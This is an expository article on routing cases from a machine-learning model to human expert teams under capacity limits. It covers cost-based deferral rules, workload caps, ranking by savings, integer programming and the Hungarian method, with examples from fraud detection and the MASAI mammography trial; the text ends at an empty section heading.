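# Assigning cases to human expert teams under workload and capacity limits

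## Why limited reviewer time changes the deferral problem

Many organisations use a machine-learning model to decide large numbers of similar cases but refer some to a team of people. A bank's model scores new account applications by their likelihood of fraud, and a hospital's model reads scans. The model can process almost any number of cases, while a person can review only a limited number each day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud detection for online shops, where models process thousands of purchases daily and human analysts review a small fraction of the most difficult ones, for example 5%.

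Deferral means handing a case from a model to a human expert, who then decides it. Learning to defer means training a system to choose which cases to defer. An expert's capacity is the most cases or hours of review they can take on in a given period, and their workload is the amount of work that arrives in that period.

A simple way to assign cases requires no learning about the experts. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), which presents a simulated dataset of fraud analysts' decisions, describes such a system. The model scores a batch of applications, flags the highest-scoring ones for human review and accepts the rest. The flagged cases then go to analysts at random. Random allocation wastes skill if the analysts are good at different things, but improving on it requires a measure of what each analyst would contribute on each case.

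### The rule without limits

That measure is expected cost, the average loss from a decision on a case, with each kind of error weighted by its cost. These costs can differ widely. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets the cost of rejecting a legitimate application at 0.057 times the cost of accepting a fraudulent one in some of its fraud scenarios, so one missed fraud counts about as much as 17 or 18 false alarms.

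Suppose that an application has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, that accepting a fraud costs 100 and that rejecting an honest customer costs 20. The model would accept the application, at an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10. A reviewer who misses a fifth of such frauds and wrongly rejects a tenth of the honest applications has an expected cost of 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 20 = 3.8. The expected saving from sending the case to the reviewer is therefore 10 − 3.8 = 6.2. But the reviewer is slightly more likely to be wrong than the model (11% against 10%), so a comparison of accuracy alone would leave the case with the model.

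With several experts and no limit on anyone's time, the best policy is to send each case to whoever has the lowest expected cost on it, the model included. Write $c_0(x)$ for the model's expected cost on case $x$, and $c_1(x)$ to $c_J(x)$ for the expected costs of the $J$ experts. The choice is then

$$r(x) = \arg\min_{j \in \{0,1,\dots,J\}} c_j(x).$$

A lemma in *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) gives the rule in this form. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) gives the same rule with expected rewards in place of costs, so each case goes to the agent with the highest expected reward. In terms of savings, the rule is to defer each case to the expert with the largest saving on it, provided that saving is above zero.

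### Four cases and two reviewers

This example applies the rule to four cases, with Ana and Ben as the only reviewers. The table gives the expected cost of each possible decision-maker on each case.

| Case | Model | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ana has the lowest figure in every row, so all four cases go to Ana. The total expected cost is 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7, compared with 27 if the model decided all four cases. Ben gets no cases, even though assigning case 1 to Ben would reduce its expected cost from 10 to 2, only one more than with Ana.

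Now suppose that Ana and Ben can take only one case each. The rule still assigns all four cases to Ana, which exceeds her limit. At least two cases have to stay with the model, and there are twelve ways to give one case to Ana and a different one to Ben. Ana's low cost on a case is no longer enough reason to give it to her, because she would then have no time for any of the others. The best assignment therefore depends on all four rows of the table together.

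The example is an instance of what Wu and colleagues call dominance, where one agent is at least as good as every other agent on every kind of case. In theory, it is then optimal to give that agent every case. They illustrate this with a radiology department that sends all its scans to its most experienced radiologist, which they call impractical because of fatigue and burnout. But an expert can be overloaded without being completely dominant. The rule assigns each deferred case to the best expert for it, however small the margin, so an expert who is very slightly better than the rest on nine out of ten deferred cases will receive all nine.

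In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) add an objection about fairness. Crowd workers who are paid by the task may welcome extra cases, but radiologists usually earn a fixed salary, so under the unlimited rule the most accurate of them would do the most work for the same pay. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of errors, citing a published case of a missed diagnosis by a radiologist who had read 162 cases in one day, when the average was 50. A single case cannot establish how quickly accuracy falls with workload, but it shows that a real workload can reach more than three times the average.

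### How learning to defer came to leave capacity out

The unlimited rule comes from older work on models that can abstain. In 1970, C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and rejections. A classifier that rejects its most uncertain cases makes fewer errors on the ones it keeps. Later versions, called rejection learning, gave every rejection the same penalty, regardless of what happened to the case afterwards.

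Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that someone still has to decide the cases a model rejects, and that this person may do no better than the model. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma passes such cases to a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should keep these cases despite its uncertainty and pass on others that the doctor knows well. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the constant penalty for rejecting a case with the human's loss on that case, and called this learning to defer. They also proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every case. Their framework had one model and one human decision-maker.

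Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, kept the single expert and put the theory on firmer ground. They wrote the loss of the whole system as

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\} + \ell_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big],$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $y$ the true answer and $m$ the expert's answer. The function $r$ equals 0 when the classifier decides and 1 when the expert does, and each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. If every error costs the same, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's most probable answer. A computer cannot easily minimise this loss directly, so Mozannar and Sontag devised a substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible label beside the real ones. They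 proved the substitute consistent, meaning that the system which minimises it makes the same decisions as the best policy.

Researchers soon extended deferral to teams. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, trained a classifier together with a component that picks one or more people from a group. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, then derived consistent loss functions for deferring to several experts.

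The formula above also explains why capacity was overlooked. The loss is an average over cases, and each case contributes a term that does not depend on the other cases. Minimising the average therefore means making the best choice for each case separately, and those choices determine how many cases reach the expert. Madras and colleagues, and later Mozannar and Sontag, allow an added penalty for each deferral. The penalty makes deferral rarer, but the number of deferrals can still change when the mix of cases changes.

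Leitão and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, make this gap one of their main criticisms of the field. They argue that learning to defer looks for the best decision-maker for a given case, while a team with limited time needs the best set of assignments for a set of cases. If one fraud analyst is better than everyone else at everything, that analyst should get only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to err, but existing methods would assign that analyst every case. The researchers accept that this may do no harm where hiring is fully flexible, as on the crowd-work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, but a bank with a fixed team of analysts doesn't have that flexibility.

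Leitão and colleagues were right that the standard methods could not guarantee a workload limit for each person, but they were putting it slightly too strongly when they called capacity management a blind spot. A year earlier, Keswani and colleagues had warned that training could put a disproportionate load on one accurate expert. They randomly left out each expert's predictions during training so that the system would rely less on any one person, though this evens out the load only roughly. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, had already divided cases between an algorithm and doctors under a fixed budget of human effort, but a budget for the whole team does not protect individual members from overload. Three years after Leitão and colleagues' paper, Nguyen and colleagues still described workload control as overlooked in the field.

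### Kinds of limit

"Limited capacity" covers several different restrictions, and a method built for one of them may break another.

The loosest limit is a cap on total deferrals. In *FiFAR*, Alves and colleagues set a deferral rate, the largest fraction of each batch that may go to the human team. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) controls the same quantity by setting a target for the share of cases that the AI decides alone. This kind of cap does not specify how the work is divided among the experts, so if Ana and Ben had a joint limit of two cases, Ana could take both.

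A cap per expert rules that out. The *FiFAR* scenarios use a table of whole numbers with a row for each batch and a column for each analyst. Each entry is the most cases that the analyst can process in that batch. In the simplest version, every analyst has the same capacity. With 5,000 cases in a batch, a deferral rate of 20% and 50 analysts, each could take 20. In other versions, capacities vary at random around that figure. The limit of one case each for Ana and Ben is also a cap per expert.

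An exact quota must be met even when using less of a reviewer's time would give a better result. Alves and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on workload constraints, first write the condition as an equality, so that each expert receives exactly the planned number of cases, and note that an inequality would make that number a maximum. The difference matters when a reviewer would do worse than the model. Suppose case 4 is the only case and Ben is the only reviewer on duty. A maximum of one would let the model keep the case at a cost of 2, while a quota of one would send it to Ben at a cost of 3. Wu and colleagues also work with exact shares, such as a hospital policy that 90% of tasks go to a model and 10% to a human expert.

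An intermediate option is to set both a minimum and a maximum. Nguyen and colleagues do this for the share of cases that each expert and the AI model receive, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) does it for human workload. A minimum can make results worse in the short run, for the same reason that a quota can. But it also keeps every reviewer supplied with cases, which Wu and colleagues point out is necessary for a system that learns as it goes to keep measuring how good each agent is.

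Counting cases makes sense if they all take about the same time. When they do not, the limit has to be in hours. A reviewer with two free hours can take eight cases of fifteen minutes or two of an hour each, and a cap of eight cases would permit a day's work in the second situation. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by giving case $x$ an amount of effort $k_x$ and requiring that the total over all the cases sent to people stay within a budget $B$:

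$$\sum_{x \in T} k_x \le B,$$

where $T$ is the set of those cases. A unit of effort can be a stretch of a doctor's time or one doctor's reading of an image, so the same budget can also pay for second opinions. Limits of this kind are not the same as a limit on spending. Wu and colleagues stress that a spending limit would allow a cheap and accurate agent to do everything, and a limit on that agent's own workload would not.

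Every limit must also specify the period it covers. In both of their papers, Alves and colleagues stress that balancing work over a month is different from balancing it each day, because an analyst with a reasonable monthly total may still get more cases in one day than they can review. The shares in Wu and colleagues' theory hold only on average over a long run, so they don't prevent this. Cases above the daily limit must either go back to the model or wait, and waiting has its own drawbacks.

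Finally, expert availability changes because analysts work in shifts, take days off and fall ill. The *FiFAR* scenarios include an absence rate, the fraction of experts missing from each batch. An absence is easy to represent as zero capacity for that period, but it is often unknown when the system is trained. Absences can do particular damage if the classifier and the deferral rule were trained jointly, because joint training lets the classifier perform poorly on cases that are likely to be deferred. Leitão and colleagues warn that when the analysts are away, those cases fall back to a model that never learned to decide them.

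## Choosing which cases to review when the team has one shared limit

The simplest limit is a cap on the team's total number of reviews. Suppose the team can review $K$ cases from a batch, and each case has the same expected cost whoever reviews it. Then the only decision is which cases to review.

### Ranking by saving

With interchangeable reviewers, the saving on case $x$ is $s(x) = c_0(x) - c_1(x)$, where $c_0(x)$ is the model's expected cost, as before, and $c_1(x)$ is now any reviewer's. If $R$ is the set of cases that go to reviewers, the total expected cost is

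$$\sum_{x \notin R} c_0(x) + \sum_{x \in R} c_1(x) = \sum_{x} c_0(x) - \sum_{x \in R} s(x).$$

The first sum on the right is the cost of letting the model decide every case. It is the same for every choice of $R$, so minimising the total cost means maximising the total saving on the reviewed cases. To do this, we sort the cases from the largest saving to the smallest and review from the top, stopping after $K$ cases or when the savings fall to zero. Swapping a reviewed case for one further down the list can never increase the total saving.

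Suppose two reviewers both have Ana's expected costs from the earlier table and can take one case each. Reviewing the four cases would save 9, 7, 3 and 1 respectively, so the reviewers should take cases 1 and 2, which reduces the total cost from 27 to 11. A third review would save another 3, so the organisation should pay at most 3 for it.

If cases take different amounts of time, it is better to rank them by saving per hour. With two hours available, two one-hour cases that save 6 each save more in total than one two-hour case that saves 10. This ranking can still choose badly when the next case doesn't fit in the remaining time, because reviewers can't do half a case. If there were only one one-hour case, it would still rank first at 6 per hour, but reviewing it would leave too little time for the two-hour case, which saves more.

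### Why uncertainty is a poor substitute

A common shortcut is to review the cases on which the model is least certain, as Chow's rejecting classifier did. This requires no data about the reviewers, but it ignores half of the saving. Take two cases and a single available review, with every error costing the same:

| Case | Model's chance of error | Human's chance of error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
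| X | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Y | 20% | 2% | 18 points |

The model's prediction is less certain for X, so ranking by uncertainty sends X to the reviewer and reduces expected errors from 0.60 to 0.55. Reviewing Y instead would reduce them to 0.42. X might be a blurred scan that nobody can read well, while Y might have a feature that a person recognises easily and the model does not.

The two rankings agree when people are equally accurate on every case, because the saving is then the model's chance of error minus a constant. Rejection learning makes this assumption. The rankings differ when cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people.

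Raghu and colleagues compared the two approaches on retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The task was to decide whether each patient needed to see a specialist. The doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the researchers' neural network about 4%, judged against a grade several doctors agreed on after discussing the image. The doctors were less likely to be wrong than the network on about 5% of the images, even though the averages favour giving every image to the network.

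To find such images in advance, the researchers trained two more networks. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other about an image, as a stand-in for human error, and the other predicted whether the diagnostic network would disagree with the doctors. The researchers ranked the images by predicted human error minus predicted network error and automated those with the highest values. The total number of doctors' readings stayed fixed, so every automated image freed a reading for another one. If there are enough readings for one per image, automating half of the images lets two doctors read each of the others. The best division reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because the right images went to doctors and partly because those images got extra opinions.

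Ranking by the diagnostic network's own uncertainty also did better than either the network or the doctors alone, but the gain was smaller. In a search for images that were safe to automate, uncertainty selected 35% of the images with no network errors among them, while the error predictors selected 44%. On a second set of images, the error predictors did no better than uncertainty at finding safe images. Ranking by the true difference in error, which nobody would know in practice, produced much larger gains than either method. Better predictions of who will be wrong may therefore help more than a slightly better diagnostic network.

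These results come from a simulation using grades the doctors had already given, so no doctor worked under the new allocation. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of human error, because it misses images on which the doctors agree but are wrong.

### A cut-off in place of a list

Sorting requires the whole batch, but a single cut-off can do the same job. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, express the limit as a share $b$ of all cases that people may decide. They prove that, for any fixed model, the best policy is to defer a case when its saving exceeds a threshold $t$, where

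$$t = \arg\min_{\tau \ge 0} \; \Big\{ \tau b + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(s(x) - \tau,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

If no more than a share $b$ of the cases have positive savings, the threshold is zero and the limit has no effect. Otherwise, the threshold rises until only a share $b$ of the cases have savings above it. In the example with savings of 9, 7, 3 and 1 and a limit of half the cases, any threshold from 3 to just under 7 selects cases 1 and 2.

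This theorem's limit holds only on average, so a day with unusually many difficult cases can still overload the team. Sorting each day's batch and taking the top $K$ avoids this, but requires waiting until all the day's cases are in.

Okati and colleagues also show that interchangeable reviewers cannot be represented by their average answer. Suppose one reviewer estimates a quantity as 2 and another as 4, when the truth is 3. Their average is right, but the case will go to only one of them, who will be wrong by 1. Therefore, $c_1(x)$ has to be the average of the reviewers' individual losses, which is higher when they disagree.

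### Training a model for the cases it keeps

The threshold rule is applied to an existing model, usually one trained to decide every case. Okati and colleagues explain why this can be a mistake. When a model has limited flexibility, improving its answers on some cases makes them slightly worse on others. If people are going to decide some of the cases, training the model to do well on those can make it less accurate on the rest for no benefit.

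The proof uses gradients, which describe how small changes to the model's parameters would change its loss. When training on all cases ends, the gradients of the individual cases sum to zero. If the gradients of the deferred cases do not sum to zero, neither do those of the remaining cases, so some small change to the parameters would improve the model on the remaining cases. That change would make the model worse on the deferred cases, but human experts now decide those.

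The researchers demonstrated this with 72 artificial data points. The correct answers followed a steep S-shaped curve in some places and a shallow one in others, while the model could use only one curve for everything. They measured the average loss in four arrangements:

| Model | Deferral rule | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to decide everything | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained to decide everything | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
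| Trained for the cases it keeps | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained for the cases it keeps | Best for the other model | 0.0031 |

Specialised training more than halved the loss, but only when the model used its own deferral rule. With the ordinary model's rule, the specialised model did worse than the ordinary one because it had to decide cases it had learned to leave to people. Staff absences could cause the same problem by forcing the model to decide those cases. The demonstration placed no effective limit on the number of reviews, so it measures the benefit of specialising but provides little evidence about what happens when reviews are scarce.

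For real data, Okati and colleagues alternate between two steps. They rank the training cases by the model's loss minus the human's loss and set aside the top cases, up to a share $b$. Then they update the model on the rest. This ranking can't be computed for a new case, because its correct answer isn't known, so they then train a second model to predict which cases should go to people. They tested the method on 24,783 tweets, which people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and on 10,000 images of galaxies. On both datasets, the method's lowest error rate was below that of the four alternatives.

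It reached those lowest error rates when people could review up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxies, far more than the 5% or so that a fraud team might review. The researchers also treated the most common human label as the correct answer, which makes people look more accurate than an independent standard would.

### Why fraud teams look at the top of the list

When a team can check only a tiny fraction of cases, the order in which a model ranks the rest has no practical effect. Fraud teams therefore often measure precision at $k$, the proportion of frauds among the $k$ cases that the model ranks as most suspicious, where $k$ is the number the team can check.

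Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how a company that processes card payments chooses which transactions to investigate. A classifier scores the transactions that earlier checks have let through, and investigators phone the cardholders whose transactions look most suspicious. One call covers all the recent transactions on a card, so the researchers recommend measuring precision by cards instead of transactions. If investigators check 100 cards in a day and find fraud on 40, the precision is 0.4. If only 50 cards had fraud that day, a perfect ranking would have scored 0.5, so the team achieved 80% of the best possible precision.

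A more common measure of a classifier is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen genuine transaction. AUC can be very misleading when frauds are rare. If there are 100,000 genuine transactions and 200 frauds, and every fraud ranks just below the most suspicious 1% of genuine transactions, the AUC is 0.99 but the first 1,000 alerts contain no fraud.

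In tests on more than 75 million transactions, with a limit of 100 cards a day, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that AUC and precision at the top of the list favored different classifiers. A classifier trained only on cards that investigators had recently checked had by far the lowest AUC, but its precision at the top was higher than that of a classifier trained on all the transactions from an earlier period. The review limit affects the model's training as well as its use, because investigators' checks are the main source of up-to-date labels.

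Precision at $k$ counts every fraud equally, so it doesn't measure how much money the reviews save. If investigators always discover the truth and prevent the loss, checking a €50 payment with a 90% chance of fraud saves €45 on average, while checking a €1,000 payment with a 10% chance saves €100. Choosing cases by precision would put the €50 payment first. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues are wary of models that give large frauds extra weight, because these can raise many false alarms and investigators may start to ignore the alerts. That concern is reasonable, but it would be better to include the effect of false alarms as a cost than to treat all frauds as equal.

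### When nobody knows how many reviews there will be

The number of reviews can itself be uncertain, for example because someone may be ill or an investigation may take all afternoon. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, handle this by working out how likely each place in the ranking is to get a review. If $W$ is the number of cases that the team will manage, the case in place $i$ gets a review with probability $w_i = P(W \ge i)$. The expected total saving is then

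$$\sum_{i} w_i \, s_{(i)},$$

where $s_{(i)}$ is the saving on the case in place $i$.

If a team is equally likely to manage one, two or three cases, the first case on its list will certainly be reviewed, the second has a 2/3 chance and the third has a 1/3 chance. If reviewing these cases would save 9, 7 and 3 respectively, the expected total saving is about 14.7. Reversing the order would reduce it to about 10.7. Vanderschueren and colleagues prove that sorting cases from the largest predicted saving to the smallest is always best, so a team with good predictions can choose the order without forecasting its capacity.

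Capacity matters more when training the model. An ordinary classifier is trained to be accurate on all cases, including the many that no one will have time to review. Vanderschueren and colleagues instead train a ranking model on the expected total above, so that mistakes count for more at ranks that are likely to be reviewed.

They compared ranking models with classifiers on 14 datasets from fraud detection, credit scoring, direct marketing and customer churn. The simulated capacity was usually around 100 cases but varied widely. Among the models that accounted for money, the ranking model averaged 0.36 on expected profit and the classifier 0.29. Among those that counted only successes, the ranking model's expected precision was 0.66 and the classifier's 0.50. The ordinary classifier scored best on a standard measure that weights every place in the ranking equally, which again shows that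 such measures are a poor guide to performance under a tight limit.

The results varied a lot between datasets. The method assumes that a case has the same payoff whoever handles it and that every case takes the same amount of work, although the researchers point out that some cases, such as large loans, may take more.

### A trial of second readings in Sweden

Breast screening provides a large real-world test of rationing reviews by score. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, even though many countries have too few breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings, so radiologists could skip many second readings if they knew in advance which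 mammograms needed one.

The trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the score determined only which ones got a second reading.

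*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

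| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

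The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's standard of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't establish that the rate fell.

Cutting second readings cannot by itself explain why the radiologists found more cancers. They could also see the risk scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on the images from examinations with scores of 8 or more. The trial tested these changes together, so it does not show how well the allocation of second readings would work alone.

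A risk score also doesn't measure how much a second reading would help. A large, obvious tumour should get a score of 10, but the first radiologist would probably find it without help. A second reading is most useful when the first reader is likely to miss a cancer. The retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected but to only 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, most of the interval cancers would therefore have had a single reading. A second reader would not have caught all of them, because in studies cited by Lång and colleagues, only 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

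The rule also used a fixed cut-off, so the amount of work varied. The manufacturer had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would score 10, but Hernström and colleagues report that only 7.2% did. A department with a fixed number of second readings per day would have to adjust the cut-off or rank each day's examinations.

The MASAI trial did not match examinations to radiologists by skill or set a separate limit for each person, so it cannot show whether doing so would have found more cancers. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which of the two study groups they would read for. The only restriction on who could read what was that single readings required more than two years of experience in breast imaging. Of the 16 radiologists, 15 met this requirement, but the number of examinations they read varied widely. Twelve read at least 5,000 a year, and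 one read about 700.

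## Assigning a batch of cases to several experts

When reviewers have different skills and separate limits, an organisation has to decide which cases to review and who reviews each one. If it knows all the cases in a batch before assigning any, it can make both decisions by solving a single optimisation problem.

### The problem in full

Let $c_{ij}$ be the expected cost of giving case $i$ to decision-maker $j$, where $j = 0$ is the model and $j = 1, \dots, J$ are the experts. Let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if decision-maker $j$ gets case $i$ and 0 otherwise. If expert $j$ can take at most $b_j$ cases, the problem is

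$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_i \sum_{j=0}^{J} c_{ij}\, x_{ij} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{j=0}^{J} x_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{for every case } i, \\
& \sum_i x_{ij} \le b_j \quad \text{for every expert } j = 1, \dots, J, \\
& x_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first condition assigns every case to exactly one decision-maker, and the second keeps each expert within their limit. The model has no such limit, so it can decide every case, and a valid assignment therefore always exists. This is an integer program, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers.

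Alves and colleagues write a similar program for fraud alerts, but maximise the sum of the estimated probabilities that each decision is correct. They also represent the model as two options, automatic acceptance and automatic rejection, each with its own estimated probability of being correct.

Wu and colleagues added a third classifier, with no workload limit and a 30% error rate, to a pair of classifiers that each had a fixed share of the work. The task was to predict which of a bank's customers would open a term deposit. Every version of their method made fewer errors than the third classifier alone, and fewer than random allocation between the original two. These comparisons don't show how much the third classifier contributed, because random allocation both leaves it out and ignores which classifier is better at which cases.

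### Where greedy assignment goes wrong

In the earlier four-case example, subtracting Ana's and Ben's expected costs from the model's gives these savings:

| Case | Ana's saving | Ben's saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |

Ana and Ben can take one case each. Greedy assignment starts with the largest saving in the table, so Ana gets case 1. Ben can then save 2 on either case 2 or case 3. The total saving is 11, which reduces the cost from 27 to 16.

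The best assignment gives case 2 to Ana and case 1 to Ben. This saves 7 + 8 = 15 and reduces the cost to 12. Ben is almost as good as Ana on case 1 but much worse on case 2, so Ana's only slot is better used on case 2.

Greedy assignment by largest saving always achieves at least half of the best possible saving. Each greedy choice blocks at most two pairings in the best assignment, one involving the same case and one involving the same slot. Neither can save more than the greedy choice, because the greedy rule always picks the largest saving still available. The total can be close to half of the best. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. If Ana would save 10 on the first case and 9 on the second, and Ben would save 9 on the first and nothing on the second, greedy assignment saves 10 and the best assignment saves 18.

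A simpler form of greedy assignment takes the cases in whatever order they come and gives each one to the best expert who still has room. Alves and colleagues use this rule in one of their baselines. The rule is not guaranteed to reach half of the best saving. If the four cases came in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, Ana would get case 4 and Ben would get case 3, for a total saving of only 3.

Wu and colleagues tested joint assignment on the term-deposit task, again with two classifiers as the decision-makers. Assigning cases in batches of 100 reduced errors modestly but consistently compared with assigning them one at a time. The system also learned how good each classifier was as results came in. Very large batches delayed this learning, so errors were lowest at intermediate batch sizes.

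### Why the best solution never needs to split a case

Integer programs can be very hard to solve. With 100 cases, ten experts and a model, there are $11^{100}$ ways to assign the cases before considering anyone's limit. Linear programs, in which the unknowns can be fractions, are much easier. In the linear version of this problem, each $x_{ij}$ can take any value from 0 to 1, so Ana could do half of a case and Ben the other half. When the limits are simple counts of cases, splitting cases never gives a better result than the best assignment of whole cases.

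Suppose Ana and Ben each do half of case 1 and half of case 2. The cost is 0.5 × (1 + 2) + 0.5 × (2 + 7) = 6. Giving case 1 to Ana and case 2 to Ben would cost 8, while the reverse would cost 4. The cost of the split assignment is the average of these two costs, so it can't be lower than both.

The same argument works for larger teams. An expert who has part of a case and a whole-number total must also have part of another case. An expert whose total isn't a whole number has spare room, because their limit is a whole number. Following the split cases from one expert to another therefore gives a trail that either forms a loop or has an expert with spare room, or the model, at each end. Moving a small amount of work along the trail keeps every case fully assigned and every expert within their limit. If this increases the cost, moving work in the opposite direction reduces it by the same amount,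 so work can always be moved in a direction that doesn't increase the cost. This can continue until a fraction becomes 0 or 1, or an expert's total becomes a whole number. Repeating the process eventually removes all the fractions.

### The Hungarian method

In 1955, Harold Kuhn published a method for solving such problems. He called it the Hungarian method because it built on the work of the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry. Carl Gustav Jacobi had already solved the problem in the nineteenth century, but this was not widely known until 2006.

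The method works on a square table of costs with one column for each slot, so an expert who can take five cases has five identical columns. In general, the model needs as many columns as there are cases, and extra rows of zeros stand for unused slots. For the four-case example, two model columns are enough because Ana and Ben will take the other two cases.

Subtracting the same number from every entry in a row reduces the cost of every complete assignment by that number, because each assignment uses exactly one entry from the row. The same is true of columns, so these subtractions never change which assignment is best. The method first subtracts the smallest entry in each row, which is 1, 2, 3 and 1 for the four cases. It then subtracts the smallest remaining entry in each column, which is 0 for Ana and 1 for each of the others. This leaves the following table:

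| Case | Ana | Ben | Model | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The subtractions add up to 10 and no remaining entry is negative, so no assignment can total less than 10. An assignment that used only zeros would total exactly 10, but none exists, because cases 1, 2 and 3 have zeros only in Ana's and Ben's columns, and Ana and Ben together can take only two of the three.

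The smallest entry for these three cases in the model's columns is 2. The method subtracts 2 from each of their rows and adds 2 back to Ana's and Ben's columns so that no entry becomes negative. This increases the total subtracted by 6 − 4 = 2, to 12, and creates new zeros for case 3 in the model's columns. A complete assignment can now be made using only zeros, with case 1 going to Ben, case 2 to Ana, and cases 3 and 4 to the model. It costs 12, and no other assignment can cost less, because with no negative entries left, every complete assignment costs at least the total subtracted. The amounts added to Ana's and Ben's columns act as charges on their time, which is the idea behind capacity prices.

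The proof also covers split cases, because the fractions in each row and column of the table still add up to one. *Lecture notes on bipartite matching* (2015) uses this kind of algorithm to prove that the linear program always has a whole-number solution.

### Minimum-cost flow

Another approach treats the cases as units flowing through a network. One unit flows from each case $i$ to a decision-maker $j$ at a cost of $c_{ij}$, and the link out of expert $j$ carries at most $b_j$ units. The best assignment is the flow that sends every unit through the network at the lowest total cost. This representation doesn't need a separate column for every slot.

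One way to find the minimum-cost flow is to start with the model deciding every case and add one expert review at a time. At each step, the algorithm chooses the change that saves the most, and it can move earlier cases to make room. In the example, it first gives case 1 to Ana and saves 9, just as greedy assignment does. It then gives case 2 to Ana and moves case 1 to Ben, which saves another 7 − 9 + 8 = 6. Greedy assignment can't move case 1 after assigning it, so its second step saves only 2.

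Wu and colleagues use minimum-cost flow to assign their batches. Both methods run in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of cases and experts. Alves and colleagues use a general constraint-programming solver for their fraud teams, although limits on case counts alone don't require one.

### Exact quotas

The same algorithms can handle quotas, in which expert $j$ must receive exactly $b_j$ cases, but the total cost can be higher than with maximums. Suppose Ben now has three slots and Ana still has one. With maximums, Ana takes case 2, Ben takes cases 1 and 3, and the model keeps case 4, for a total cost of 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 10. A quota of three would force Ben to take case 4 as well. His expected cost on it is 3 and the model's is 2, so the total would rise to 11.

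A quota can make a team less accurate than its best member. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, two language models answered multiple-choice questions, one with 47% accuracy and the other with 32%. If the better model must answer exactly 20% of the questions, assigning them at random gives an average accuracy of 35%. Choosing questions to suit each model improved on random assignment by at most 6.2 percentage points at any of the shares tested. The pair could therefore reach about 41% at most, while the better model would have scored 47% by answering every question.

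### When cases take different amounts of time

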